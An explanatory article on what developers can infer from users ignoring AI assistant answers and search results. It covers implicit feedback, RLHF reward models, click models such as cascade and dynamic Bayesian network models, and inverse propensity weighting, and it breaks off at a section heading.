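# Inferring what users want from what they ignore in AI assistants

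## What can an assistant learn from something a user did not do?

Implicit feedback is evidence of people's preferences from their ordinary behaviour, such as clicking a link, copying a paragraph or leaving a page. Explicit feedback is a judgement people give on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Search engines and recommender systems (the software behind lists of suggested films or products) have learned from clicks for more than two decades. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep logs too, but these record less behaviour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) points out that clicks barely exist in many of these products. Much of what an assistant offers gets no recorded reaction, which is called non-engagement. Developers want to know how much they can infer from non-engagement about what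 users want, and whether they can train a model on it without teaching it the wrong thing.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant why her sourdough comes out dense. The assistant answers in about 300 words that the starter may be weak, the dough may need longer to rise, or the oven may be too cool. She reads the answer, copies none of it, presses neither the thumbs-up nor the thumbs-down button, and closes the tab. The company's log now contains her question, the answer, the time of each, and perhaps the moment the tab closed. The log does not show whether she read the answer, so the company does not know that she did.

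When a user doesn't act on something in a response, the company may not be able to tell whether she saw it. Chang and colleagues used webcams to estimate where paid crowd workers looked while questioning language models. The workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the task, but some barely read the response. Part of this may be measurement error, since webcam estimates are rough, but people at home have less reason to read to the end than paid workers do.

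She may also have read the answer and found it useless. Perhaps she already knew all about starters and went to ask a friend who bakes. Users don't often say when an answer is useless. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 199 complaints, but more than 15,000 cases in which users repeated or reworded their request.

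A user who asks for advice about dough and doesn't click the copy button may still have liked the answer, since she would use it in the kitchen and not in a document. She may also have left because the phone rang or because she had what she came for. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, and attributes this to users often ending the conversation once satisfied. This is plausible, though the figure could also be low because few users were satisfied.

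A user may not respond to an answer because they did not see it, disliked it, liked it but had nothing to do, were interrupted, or were already satisfied. Only dislike gives a developer a reason to steer the model away from the answer. A user can also have a mixed reaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a user who searched for "Conference poster layout", had the AI-written overview in view for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A model built to interpret such logs found a possible sign that the overview was too long and a sign that the user had adopted the layout it recommended. On the feedback form, the user ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank. The form offers those reasons only to people who rate their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, so this user had apparently taken the advice but was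 still not content.

### What each kind of ignoring leaves in the log

"Ignoring" covers several behaviours, and they differ in how much evidence they leave that the user ever met the item in question.

| Kind | What the user does | Evidence of exposure in the log |
|---|---|---|
| No click | Leaves a displayed link or source alone | The page displayed the link; whether the user looked that far down is unknown |
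| Skip | Passes over a delivered item and goes on to something else | The item arrived and the user was still active afterwards |
| Dismissal | Closes or rejects a suggestion with a button or a key | The user noticed that something was there, though perhaps not what it was |
| No reaction | Neither copies nor rates an answer, nor replies to it | The assistant delivered the answer, and nothing more |
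| Abandonment | Ends a query, session or conversation with no further recorded action | The time of the last recorded event; the user may have gone before or after reading |

A dismissal is an action, and it is the firmest evidence in the table, but its motive can be unclear because people also close good suggestions that arrive at a bad moment. A missing click is weaker evidence, because the user may not have looked at the result. Search researchers distinguish between displaying a result and the user looking at it (examination). They have found that a result's position on the screen affects whether users look at it and whether they choose it, regardless of its quality (position bias). Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that users may leave without clicking (abandonment) because they found the answer on the results page,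 and that those who do click may land on a poor result.

Timing can supply some of the missing information. Hong and colleagues flag a "skim" when the user's next message comes within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer. They found 756 such cases in their 40,000 sessions. But they set the thresholds by looking at skims that came just before a click on the dislike button, so the rule may also flag satisfied users who found what they needed in the first line. The rule also needs a next message, so it can't be applied to the woman with the sourdough, who sent none.

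### Why developers want these signals

Implicit feedback is attractive because of how companies train assistants. After its initial training, a language model can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to give the answer a person would want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to give it that tendency.

The method has two stages. In the first, people judge answers, often by picking the better of two, and developers use the judgements to train a separate reward model. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers people would probably prefer. In the second stage, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the assistant from changing too much from its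 starting version.

Nobody needs to judge individual answers during the second stage, so the reward model's errors pass into the assistant. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this danger. Implicit feedback would come in at the first stage, where a developer could label every copied answer 1 and every uncopied answer 0, and train the reward model to predict the label. The sourdough answer would get a 0. If the woman baked a better loaf the next day, the training would push the assistant away from an answer that worked.

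Companies could avoid that risk by paying people to judge answers, but this costs money, and the paid judges are not the users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. Thumbs buttons are meant to solve this by asking the users themselves.

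Users rarely press the rating buttons. The best measurement comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google between March and May 2025. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings fell in about 2% of the conversations. One company's programmers are a narrow sample, but other counts are similar or lower. Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button in their 40,000 sessions (0.16%), a figure that leaves out likes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and Chang and colleagues repeat this higher figure, but neither paper measured it. It is also a share of users rather than turns, so someone who rates one answer a year would count.

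Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of feedback to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work, and Hong and colleagues observe that a rating does almost nothing for the task at hand. The design of feedback tools makes the scarcity worse. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features and found that the tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users might gain. Companies could ask more often, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests lower satisfaction.

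Ratings are scarce, and the few users who give them are probably not typical, which is the more serious problem. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes a bias towards more expressive people, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that they may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose raw ratings put its quality at 34%, while a corrected estimate put it at 83%. If both numbers are shares of good answers, users must have rated bad answers more than nine times as often as good ones. The 83% is an estimate, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but even half that distortion would make raw ratings a poor guide.

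Implicit signals could cover more turns than ratings do, with no extra effort from the user. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up prompt, they found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share that had ratings. About three quarters of all turns were still neutral, and whether a developer can use the turns without a signal depends on some arithmetic.

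### How much an uncopied answer reveals

In a hypothetical example, users like 70% of an assistant's answers, copy 20% of the ones they like, and copy none of the ones they dislike. Of 100 answers, they like 70 and copy 14. That leaves 86 uncopied answers, of which they like 56 and dislike 30. The probability that a user likes an uncopied answer is therefore 56/86, or about 65%.

Before checking whether the user copied an answer, the developer would have estimated a 70% chance that it was good. Learning that the user did not copy it lowers that estimate by five points, to about 65%. A developer who marked all 86 uncopied answers as bad would be wrong about 56 of them.

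If users instead copy 90% of the answers they like, with everything else unchanged, they copy 63 of the 100 answers and leave 37, of which they liked only 7. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is then 7/37, or about 19%. A missing copy is now decent evidence of dislike, even though the assistant is as good as before and the event in the log is the same.

The general formula is a small application of Bayes' rule. Write *p* for the share of answers that users like, and *a* for the action propensity, the probability that a user reacts visibly (here, by copying) when an answer merits it. Uncopied answers are either liked but left alone, with probability *p*(1 − *a*), or disliked, with probability 1 − *p*. Hence:

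P(liked | not copied) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *pa*)

Silence is informative only where satisfied users usually act. If few of them do, *a* is close to zero and the result stays close to *p*, so the developer has learned almost nothing. The result falls toward zero as *a* approaches one.

The inference also depends on dissatisfied users acting differently from satisfied ones. The example assumed that nobody copies a bad answer, but people do, for instance to show a colleague how wrong it is. Hong and colleagues make the same point about sharing, which may express satisfaction or an intention to complain. If users copied 20% of the answers they disliked as well as 20% of those they liked, the probability that a user liked an uncopied answer would be 0.56/0.80, which is 70% again, so the missing copy would carry no information.

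Users can be very unlikely to react to a message, even one they like, so a missing reaction can be very weak evidence of dislike. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart, the reaction they chose as their signal. If users like 70% of those messages and give hearts only to ones they like, the absence of a heart lowers the probability that a user liked a message from 70% to 69.97%. Han and colleagues label every message without a heart 0, which is correct for the model they set out to build, one that predicts hearts, but those labels would be a very unreliable record of dislike.

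How likely users are to copy an answer they like also varies within a single product. Wang and colleagues, whose training method tries to allow for this, observe that users may copy a satisfactory answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even one they enjoy. Imagine a log split evenly between factual questions, where users copy 90% of the answers they like, and chat, where they copy 20%. A developer who pools the two will conclude that users liked about 51% of the uncopied answers. That is too high for the factual questions, where the true figure is 19%, and too low for the chat, where it is 65%.

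These calculations assume that the action propensity is known, but the log does not contain it. In the first example, users copied 14% of all answers because they liked 70% and copied 20% of those. A much worse assistant, whose users like only 20% of its answers but copy 70% of the ones they like, would have the same 14% copy rate. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is 65% for the better assistant and 7% for the worse one. A developer cannot tell the two assistants apart by counting copies, so the propensity has to come from other evidence or an assumption.

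## Why is an unclicked search result not a rejected one?

To interpret an uncopied answer, a developer needs to know how often satisfied users copy. To interpret an unclicked search result, a developer first needs to know how often people look at results in that position on the page, because people can't reject a result they never saw. Search researchers measured this in the mid-2000s with eye tracking.

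### Where searchers look before they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, concluded from eye-tracking that clicks are "informative but biased". The same team extended the work in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions, starting from Google. Five required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 students. It recorded fixations, which are pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds on one spot. They counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation fell on its title, snippet or web address.

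The students viewed the first two results about equally often and the lower ones much less. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where they usually had to scroll to see more. They mostly worked from the top down and clicked before they had seen everything. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% of the time and the fifth less than 9% of the time. Before clicking the third, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the fourth 48% of the time. The true figures are probably a little higher, since the tracker registered a look at the first result before only 91% of the clicks on it.

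So when a student clicked the first result and left, the missing click on the fifth was hardly ever a judgement of the fifth.

In a second phase, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and placed a program between them and Google. The program removed the advertisements and showed the results in Google's order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole list reversed. Each student saw only one of these arrangements, and none suspected any manipulation. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising they looked, without seeing the order on the student's page.

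The students did respond to quality. When the list was reversed, they looked further down it, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But the judges had ranked the results they clicked lower, on average, than those clicked by students with the normal list (2.45 against 2.10). Whether a result gets a click therefore depends partly on the results around it, and people might click a result on a bad page that they would ignore on a good one.

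### Position bias and trust bias

The students viewed the first two results about equally often, yet they clicked the first far more often. Google may have put the better result first, or the top position may attract clicks by itself. To separate these explanations, Joachims and colleagues looked at the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
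|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If only relevance mattered, the better result would win equally often in either place. With Google's order, it won 19 times out of 20 when it came first and 2 times out of 7 when it came second. When Google gets the order wrong, though, the second result may be only slightly better, so students could easily miss the difference. The swapped pages address this by putting Google's top-ranked result second. When the judges preferred that result, it still won only 7 times out of 17. The counts are small, but chance would rarely produce either gap (p = 0.003 in both cases).

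Joachims and colleagues conjecture that the students trusted Google to put the best result on top. Later researchers call this trust bias, which *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023) describes as relying on the search engine's order and clicking top results regardless of relevance. Trust bias differs from the effect of position on what people see, because a user with trust bias may well have looked at the result she passed over, which may even be better than the one she clicked.

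The equal viewing counts rule out the idea that students simply overlooked the second result, but they don't show that students compared the two. In the first phase, 43% of clicks on the first result came before any recorded look at the second. Students who clicked the first acceptable result would produce much the same data, even if they had no special trust in Google. The experiment is good evidence that position affects clicks even near the top of the page, where nearly everyone looks, but weaker evidence of why.

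### Comparing a clicked result with the ones above it

Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are poor absolute judgments of relevance but might be good relative ones. They tested a rule called "Click > Skip Above", under which a user prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. Suppose a woman clicks the first, third and fifth of ten results. She probably saw the second before she clicked the third. Under the rule, she prefers the third result to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. The rule gives no preferences involving results six to ten.

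In the first phase, these preferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time when the judges had a preference. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so the rule came fairly close to what explicit ratings could achieve. In the second phase, agreement was 83.1%, and neither the swap nor the reversal changed it significantly. It fell to 78.2% when judges assessed the web pages instead of the listings. With the normal list, a person clicking at random would probably score below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the rule only contradicts Google's order, which is right more often than not.

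In exchange for this accuracy, the rule discards most non-clicks. In the first phase, students clicked an average of 0.9 results per query, leaving about nine unclicked on a page of ten. The rule produced 1.37 preferences per query, so at most 15% of the non-clicks can have entered a comparison. A search contributes nothing if the user clicks only the top result or doesn't click at all.

Joachims and colleagues also tried to recover some of the discarded non-clicks by assuming that users prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one immediately below it. Agreement with the judges was 84.1% in the first phase, but this figure is misleading because such pairs mostly match the order Google had already chosen. A user who clicked the top result every time would have scored 62.4%. On the reversed lists, where Google's order could not raise agreement, it was 70%. This suggests that people often see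 the next result, though less reliably than the ones above.

A results page without clicks became much easier to interpret when the student reworded the query and clicked something. About 40% of queries in the second phase drew no click. When a reworded query then led to a click, judges preferred the clicked page to the top result of the ignored list 85.4% of the time. Part of that preference came from the better wording, since judges preferred the top result of a later query to that of an earlier one 69.4% of the time, regardless of clicks.

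Skip-above preferences always favor a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, so a search engine trained on them tends to learn the reverse of its current ranking, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*. We also can't tell from these pairs whether the preferred result was any good. And an assistant that gives a single answer produces no such pairs, because there is no higher-ranked answer to compare it with.

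### The position-based model

Click models offer a way to use the non-clicks that the rule discards. A click model describes, in probabilities, how people move through a list and decide what to click. Researchers fit the model to a log and use it to estimate how appealing each result is. Most start from the examination hypothesis, which Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, trace to Richardson and colleagues. It holds that people click a result only if they examine it and find it relevant:

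P(click) = P(examined) × P(click | examined)

The second factor is how relevant the result looks to the user from its listing. She can't judge the page itself until she opens it.

The position-based model adds the assumption that the chance that a user examines a result depends only on the result's position. If she examines that position with probability *e*, and clicks the result with probability *r* once she has examined it, then the probability of a click is *re*.

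Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being relevant to a user, and she clicks every relevant result she examines and no others. If the result is ranked high enough that she has a 90% chance of examining it, she clicks it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and leaves it unclicked with probability 0.55. The probability that the result is relevant but she doesn't examine it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that an unclicked result in this position is relevant is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

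If the same result is in a position where she has only a 10% chance of examining it, the chance of no click rises to 0.95, and the chance that she missed a relevant result is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the unclicked result was relevant is therefore 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. The missing click lowers the estimate by less than three points from 50%, whereas in the high position it was close to a rejection. The general formula is *p*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *pe*), where *p* is the prior probability of relevance and *e* is the probability of examination. This is the formula for uncopied answers with *e* in place of the action propensity.

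Under this model, the user's other clicks don't affect the chance that an unclicked result is relevant. An unclicked third result has the same chance whether she last clicked above it, below it or not at all. The model implies that she examined the last result she clicked and that it looked relevant, but it doesn't represent whether that result satisfied her.

To use the formula, a developer has to know *e*. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, notes that people engage with top results both because they are prominent and because they are usually the most relevant. The average click rate at each position mixes these two causes, so it exaggerates the effect of position. A developer can get a better estimate by showing the same result in different positions. If users click it 30% of the time in first position and 10% of the time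 in fourth, its appeal is the same in both, so users examine the fourth position a third as often as the first. Some of this variation happens by accident when a search engine's rankings change. Demsyn-Jones describes a deliberate randomisation programme at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. Methods that correct training data for position bias depend on such estimates.

Chapelle and Zhang found a case where the position-based view fails badly. In Britain, users who searched for "myspace" usually saw uk.myspace.com first. When www.myspace.com came first instead, users clicked it in 97% of searches, but when it came second they clicked it in only 11%. A position model that combined position and appeal in a slightly different formula predicted a click rate of 21% for it in first place. A result in second place normally gets about half the clicks it would get in first, so under the model the low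 rate in second place implied an unappealing result. Users were skipping a very good result because the one above it had already given them what they wanted.

### The cascade model

The cascade model allows for this by making examination depend on the results above. The user starts at the top and considers each result in turn. If it looks relevant she clicks it and leaves, and otherwise she goes on to the next. For the third result to get a click, she must have passed over the first two:

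P(click on result 3) = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)*r*₃

If all three results have an *r* of 0.5, the first gets clicked in 50% of searches, the second in 25% and the third in 12.5%, although they are equally appealing.

Under this model, the user examined and rejected every result above the one she clicked. She stopped looking once she clicked, so the missing clicks below that result carry no information. If she clicked nothing, the model implies that she examined and rejected the whole list.

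Craswell, Zoeter, Taylor and Ramsey tested the idea in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008) by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. They compared four hypotheses with each other and with a simple statistical model. The cascade best explained clicks in the top positions. Simpler explanations did not fit well, including that some users click the top result indiscriminately or that attention just declines down the page.

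The cascade model was less accurate for results lower down the list. *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), a blog post that summarises the paper, reports that the most accurate model there assumed that users look at every result and that position has no effect. Craswell and Taylor suggest that people may take the first good result near the top and, if there isn't one, look over the whole list before choosing. If so, when a user clicks nothing near the top, a non-click near the bottom may be stronger evidence of rejection than its position suggests.

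The eye-tracking data only roughly support the cascade model. In the study by Joachims and colleagues, students who clicked the third result had looked at the first one beforehand only 74% of the time. Some of the missing looks are measurement error, but people probably also skip results.

### The user browsing model

Georges Dupret and Benjamin Piwowarski of Yahoo Research proposed a model in 2008 that lets users skip a result without examining it. *Modeling how searchers look at search results* (2008) quotes their paper at length. The probability of examination depends on the result's position, *k*, and on its distance, *d*, from the last click above it:

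P(click) = *r* × *e*(*k*, *d*)

The researchers reason that a long run of dull listings discourages a user, who then gives up. A click restarts the count. They use the data to estimate how quickly attention fades, fitting a separate *e* for each combination of position and distance.

Under this model, the user probably examined any unclicked result above the last click. Dupret and Piwowarski report that users almost always see the result directly after a clicked one, so a non-click there is close to a rejection. Further below the last click, a non-click is weaker evidence of rejection. If there are no clicks on the page, the user is less likely to have seen a result the further down it is.

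Under the cascade model, by contrast, users never see the result just below a click. Joachims and colleagues found 70% agreement for pairs of a clicked result and the one just below it on reversed lists, which fits better with users seeing the lower result at least some of the time. Dupret and Piwowarski report that their model performed much better than earlier ones. Chapelle and Zhang made no formal comparison, but their preliminary tests suggested that it had the same trouble as the position models with cases like "myspace". The model uses distance from a click, which doesn't reflect how good the clicked result was.

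### The dynamic Bayesian network model

Chapelle and Zhang's model distinguishes a result that looks good from one that satisfies the user. It processes the list from the top in four steps.

1. The user examines the first result.
2. If she examines a result, she clicks it with probability *r*.
3. If she clicks, the page satisfies her with probability *s*, and she stops.
4. If she has not been satisfied, she goes on to the next result with probability γ (gamma) and gives up with probability 1 − γ.

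She therefore examines the next result with probability γ after a non-click and γ(1 − *s*) after a click. The cascade model is the special case where γ and *s* both equal 1, so she never gives up and every click satisfies her.

The user must have examined every unclicked result above her last click and found none of them appealing. The last click may have satisfied her, or she may have been disappointed and given up. A non-click below it is weak evidence against a result if the last clicked page usually satisfies people, and stronger evidence if it usually disappoints them. If she clicked nothing, she may have given up anywhere in the list. The model fitted Chapelle and Zhang's data best with a γ of 0.9, so a user who finds nothing attractive has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of reaching the tenth result.

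To compare the four models, suppose a page has three results, each with a 50% chance of being relevant, and the user clicks only the second. In the position-based and user browsing models, suppose the user has a 95% chance of examining the first result. The chance of examining the third is 60% in the position-based model and 90% in the user browsing model, because it comes right after a click. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, γ is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5.

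| Model | Chance that the unclicked first result was relevant | Meaning of the click on the second result | Chance that the unclicked third result was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 5% | It looked relevant | 29% |
| Cascade | 0% | It satisfied the user, who left | 50% |
| User browsing | 5% | It looked relevant, and the user probably saw the next result | 9% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0% | It looked relevant, and there is a 65% chance that it satisfied the user | 35% |

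The models differ little in how they treat an unclicked result above the click. An unclicked result below the click can count as anything from a likely rejection to no information at all, depending on the model.

To test their model, Chapelle and Zhang used 58 million search sessions from Britain. They took results that had sometimes appeared first and sometimes lower, hid the sessions in which they came first, and predicted the hidden click rates from the rest. Their model made the smallest errors, and for www.myspace.com it predicted 95% against the true 97%. Setting γ to 1 made predictions only slightly worse. The user then stops only when satisfied, so her last click must have satisfied her and she saw nothing below it. This makes *r* much simpler to calculate. Apart from a small statistical adjustment, it is the number of clicks a result received divided by the number of times it appeared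 at or above the last click. Non-clicks further down are not counted, much as under the skip-above rule.

Separating appeal from satisfaction made little difference to ranking quality. Chapelle and Zhang ranked results by estimated relevance and compared the rankings with editors' judgements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect top five. Their model scored 0.748, the cascade model 0.730 and the position model that failed on "myspace" 0.705. Ranking by appeal alone scored 0.744, which was not significantly lower than their full model.

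A model that predicts clicks accurately may still be wrong about what non-clicks mean. Srikant and colleagues found that one model can predict clicks better than another but estimate relevance less accurately. Chapelle and Zhang had to exclude the roughly 3% of sessions in which users clicked results out of order. Their model also assumes that a user who doesn't click isn't satisfied, although they recognise that she may find what she needs in the listing itself.

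### Other reasons for passing over a result

Chapelle and Zhang found that people often clicked no search results because they had clicked an advertisement or a spelling suggestion instead. A click at the top of the page can mean that the user never examined the results, while a click on "next" suggests that the results didn't satisfy her. When the researchers added these clicks to their model, its ranking score rose from 0.748 to 0.765. If a log leaves out part of the page, a user who clicked there can look like one who rejected every result.

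Users may also want something different from what an expert would recommend. Chapelle and Zhang inferred users' preferences from clicks and found that they disagreed with editors' preferences in 20% of pairs. People searching for "adobe" mostly clicked the link to Acrobat Reader, though the company's homepage seemed the most relevant result. People searching for "travel insurance" favoured well-known insurers over small specialists whose pages were more relevant. They may have skipped the specialists only because they didn't recognise the names.

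All four models treat a result's relevance to a query as a fixed number. Srikant and colleagues at Google doubted this for advertisements. Someone who types the name of a camera may want to buy it today or only to read about it, and advertisements suit the buyer much better. To test this, the researchers looked only at cases where the user had clicked something below a given advertisement, reasoning that she must have examined the advertisement too. If relevance were fixed, whether she had also clicked something above the advertisement would not affect how likely she was to click it. But users who had clicked something above it were about 2.7 times as likely to click it as users who had not.

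Part of that gap could still come from users not looking at the advertisements, since students in the eye-tracking study sometimes clicked a result without having looked at all those above it. But users would have to miss advertisements very often to explain a factor of 2.7, and advertisements sit in short blocks that are easy to scan. Many of the people who passed over the camera advertisements had probably seen them but weren't shopping. So even when we know a user looked at something and didn't click it, we can't conclude that she thought it was poor, because she may have come for something else.

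## How does inverse propensity weighting correct for what users never saw?

Inverse propensity weighting corrects clicks using a click model's estimate of how often users examine each position on the page. The propensity is the probability that a user examines a displayed result, and each click counts as 1 divided by that probability. If users examine a position one time in five, a click there counts as five, because for every user who looked and clicked, about four more would have clicked if they had looked.

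*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) showed how to train a search engine on clicks weighted in this way. Estimating relevance with a click model usually requires many searches with the same query. This method uses the click model only to weight individual clicks, so it also works where queries rarely repeat, as when people search their own files.

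### Two equally good results

Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each, and each result is relevant to 30% of users. Users have an 80% chance of examining the result higher on the page and a 20% chance of examining the lower one. They click whenever they examine a result and find it relevant. The higher result gets about 240 clicks and the lower one about 60, so the higher one looks four times as good by raw clicks.

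Weighting removes the difference. The 240 clicks count as 240/0.8 = 300, and the 60 clicks count as 60/0.2 = 300. Out of 1,000 displays, both results get an estimated relevance of 0.30, which is correct.

The estimate for the high result is more reliable. Its standard error, which is how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 0.017, compared with 0.038 for the low result. If *r* is the relevance, *e* the probability of examination and *n* the number of displays, the standard error is √(*r*(1/*e* − *r*)/*n*). The search engine would have to show the low result about five times as often to estimate its relevance equally well.

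The correction also requires an accurate value of *e*. If the developer enters 0.1 for the low result when the true value is 0.2, the 60 clicks count as 600 and the estimate becomes 0.60. The developer could not detect the mistake from the click counts, and collecting more clicks would make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

### Deriving the estimate

A search engine has to choose an order for its results. Joachims and colleagues score an order by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower score is better. For one search, let *r*(*d*) be 1 if the user would find result *d* relevant and 0 if not, and let rank(*d*) be its position in a new order that the developer is considering. The true score is a sum over all the results:

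*S* = Σ rank(*d*) × *r*(*d*)

The log doesn't contain *r*(*d*), so the developer has to estimate *S* from clicks on the old order.

1. Assume that the user clicks a result exactly when she examines it and finds it relevant. If *o*(*d*) is 1 when she examines the result and 0 when she doesn't, the click is *c*(*d*) = *o*(*d*) × *r*(*d*).
2. Assume that the developer knows *e*(*d*), the probability that she examines the result where the old order put it. Weight each click by 1/*e*(*d*), which gives the estimate Ŝ = Σ rank(*d*) × *c*(*d*) / *e*(*d*).
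3. Take the average of Ŝ over everything the user might happen to examine. Only *o*(*d*) varies, so the average is Σ rank(*d*) × *r*(*d*) × E[*o*(*d*)] / *e*(*d*), where E means "the average of". This holds even if examining one result makes her more likely to examine the next.
4. The average of *o*(*d*) is *e*(*d*), so the two cancel and leave Σ rank(*d*) × *r*(*d*), which is *S*. The cancellation requires *e*(*d*) to be greater than zero for every relevant result.

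The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average. It can be far off for a single search, so the developer averages it over many searches.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In the position-based model, *e* depends only on the result's position. But if patient users scroll further and also find more results relevant, the people who would like a low-ranked result are more likely than average to reach it, and their clicks on it get too much weight.

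Weights can change the order of results. Suppose result A is relevant to 30% of users, who examine it 80% of the time, and result B is relevant to 40%, who examine it 20% of the time. Over 1,000 searches, A gets 240 clicks and B gets 80. With unweighted clicks, the score is 400 with A first and 560 with B first, so the developer would put A on top. With weights, the clicks count as 300 for A and 400 for B, and the score is 1,100 with A first and 1,000 with B first, so the developer would correctly put B on top.

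### What happens to the non-clicks

In this estimate, *c*(*d*) is zero for every result the user didn't click. A non-click adds nothing to the score, so the developer doesn't have to work out whether the user rejected the result or never saw it. The estimate can ignore non-clicks because the score only counts relevant results. An irrelevant result adds nothing wherever it is ranked, so the developer needs no examples of rejection.

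Unclicked results can still be ranked lower. When Joachims and colleagues train a search engine, they penalise it for each result it scores above a clicked one, and they multiply the penalty by 1/*e*. This often pushes down good results that users rarely examine. When somebody does click such a result, the click carries a large weight because *e* is small, and the result is pushed back up. Over enough searches the two effects balance correctly, but a result that nobody ever clicks is never pushed back up.

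People also click on things by mistake. Suppose users click 90% of the relevant results they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones. The estimated score is then wrong, but Joachims and colleagues prove that the best order still gets the best score on average. The positions on a page add up to the same total however the results are ordered, so the mistaken clicks add the same amount to every order's score. In their simulations, weighted training still did better than unweighted training when 59.8% of clicks were on irrelevant results. But the proof assumes that mistakes are equally common in every position.

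### Clipping and doubly robust estimation

If users examine a result only 1% of the time, one accidental click on it counts as 100. In simulations with few clicks, Joachims and colleagues found that weighted training did worse than training that ignored position bias. Developers can limit this problem by clipping, which means setting a floor, such as 10%, and raising any smaller examination probability to it.

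Suppose that users examine a result 5% of the time and that its true relevance is 0.30. With a floor of 10%, each click counts as 10 instead of 20, so the estimate averages 0.15, half the true value, but it varies less. With 100 displays, the root-mean-square error is about 0.24 without clipping and 0.19 with it. With 1,000 displays, it is about 0.08 without clipping and 0.15 with it. Clipping therefore helps only when data are scarce. Joachims and colleagues choose the floor by testing it on clicks held out from training.

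Clipping deliberately overstates small probabilities, which is safer than understating them. At worst, overstating them gives all clicks the same weight, which amounts to no correction, whereas understating them can inflate the weight of a few clicks without limit. In the simulations, training with overstated probabilities still beat unweighted training, while training with understated ones could do harm.

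Doubly robust estimation uses predictions to make up for some of what clipping loses. The developer trains a model to predict how relevant each result is, then uses the weighted data to correct the predictions. If the log shows whether each outcome was observable, as it does in many applications, the corrected estimate is right on average when either the predictions or the propensities are right, which explains the name.

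Clicks don't fit this scheme, because the log doesn't show whether a user who didn't click had examined the result. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, gets around this by using the expected examination at each rank in place of the actual examination. In a simple version, with *q* for the predicted relevance, the estimate for a result is:

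*q* + (click rate − *e* × *q*) / max(*e*, floor)

Suppose the model predicts a relevance of 0.25 for the result that users examine 5% of the time. In 1,000 displays, the developer expects 12.5 clicks and gets 15. With a floor of 10%, the 2.5 extra clicks count as 25, which raises the estimate to 0.275, compared with 0.15 from clipping alone.

In this version, though, a wrong *e* distorts the estimate even when the prediction is good, because *e* also determines how many clicks the developer expects. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.30 for the low result in the first example, and the developer again enters 0.1 for *e* instead of the correct 0.2. She expects 30 clicks, gets 60, and wrongly raises the estimate to 0.60.

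### How developers estimate examination

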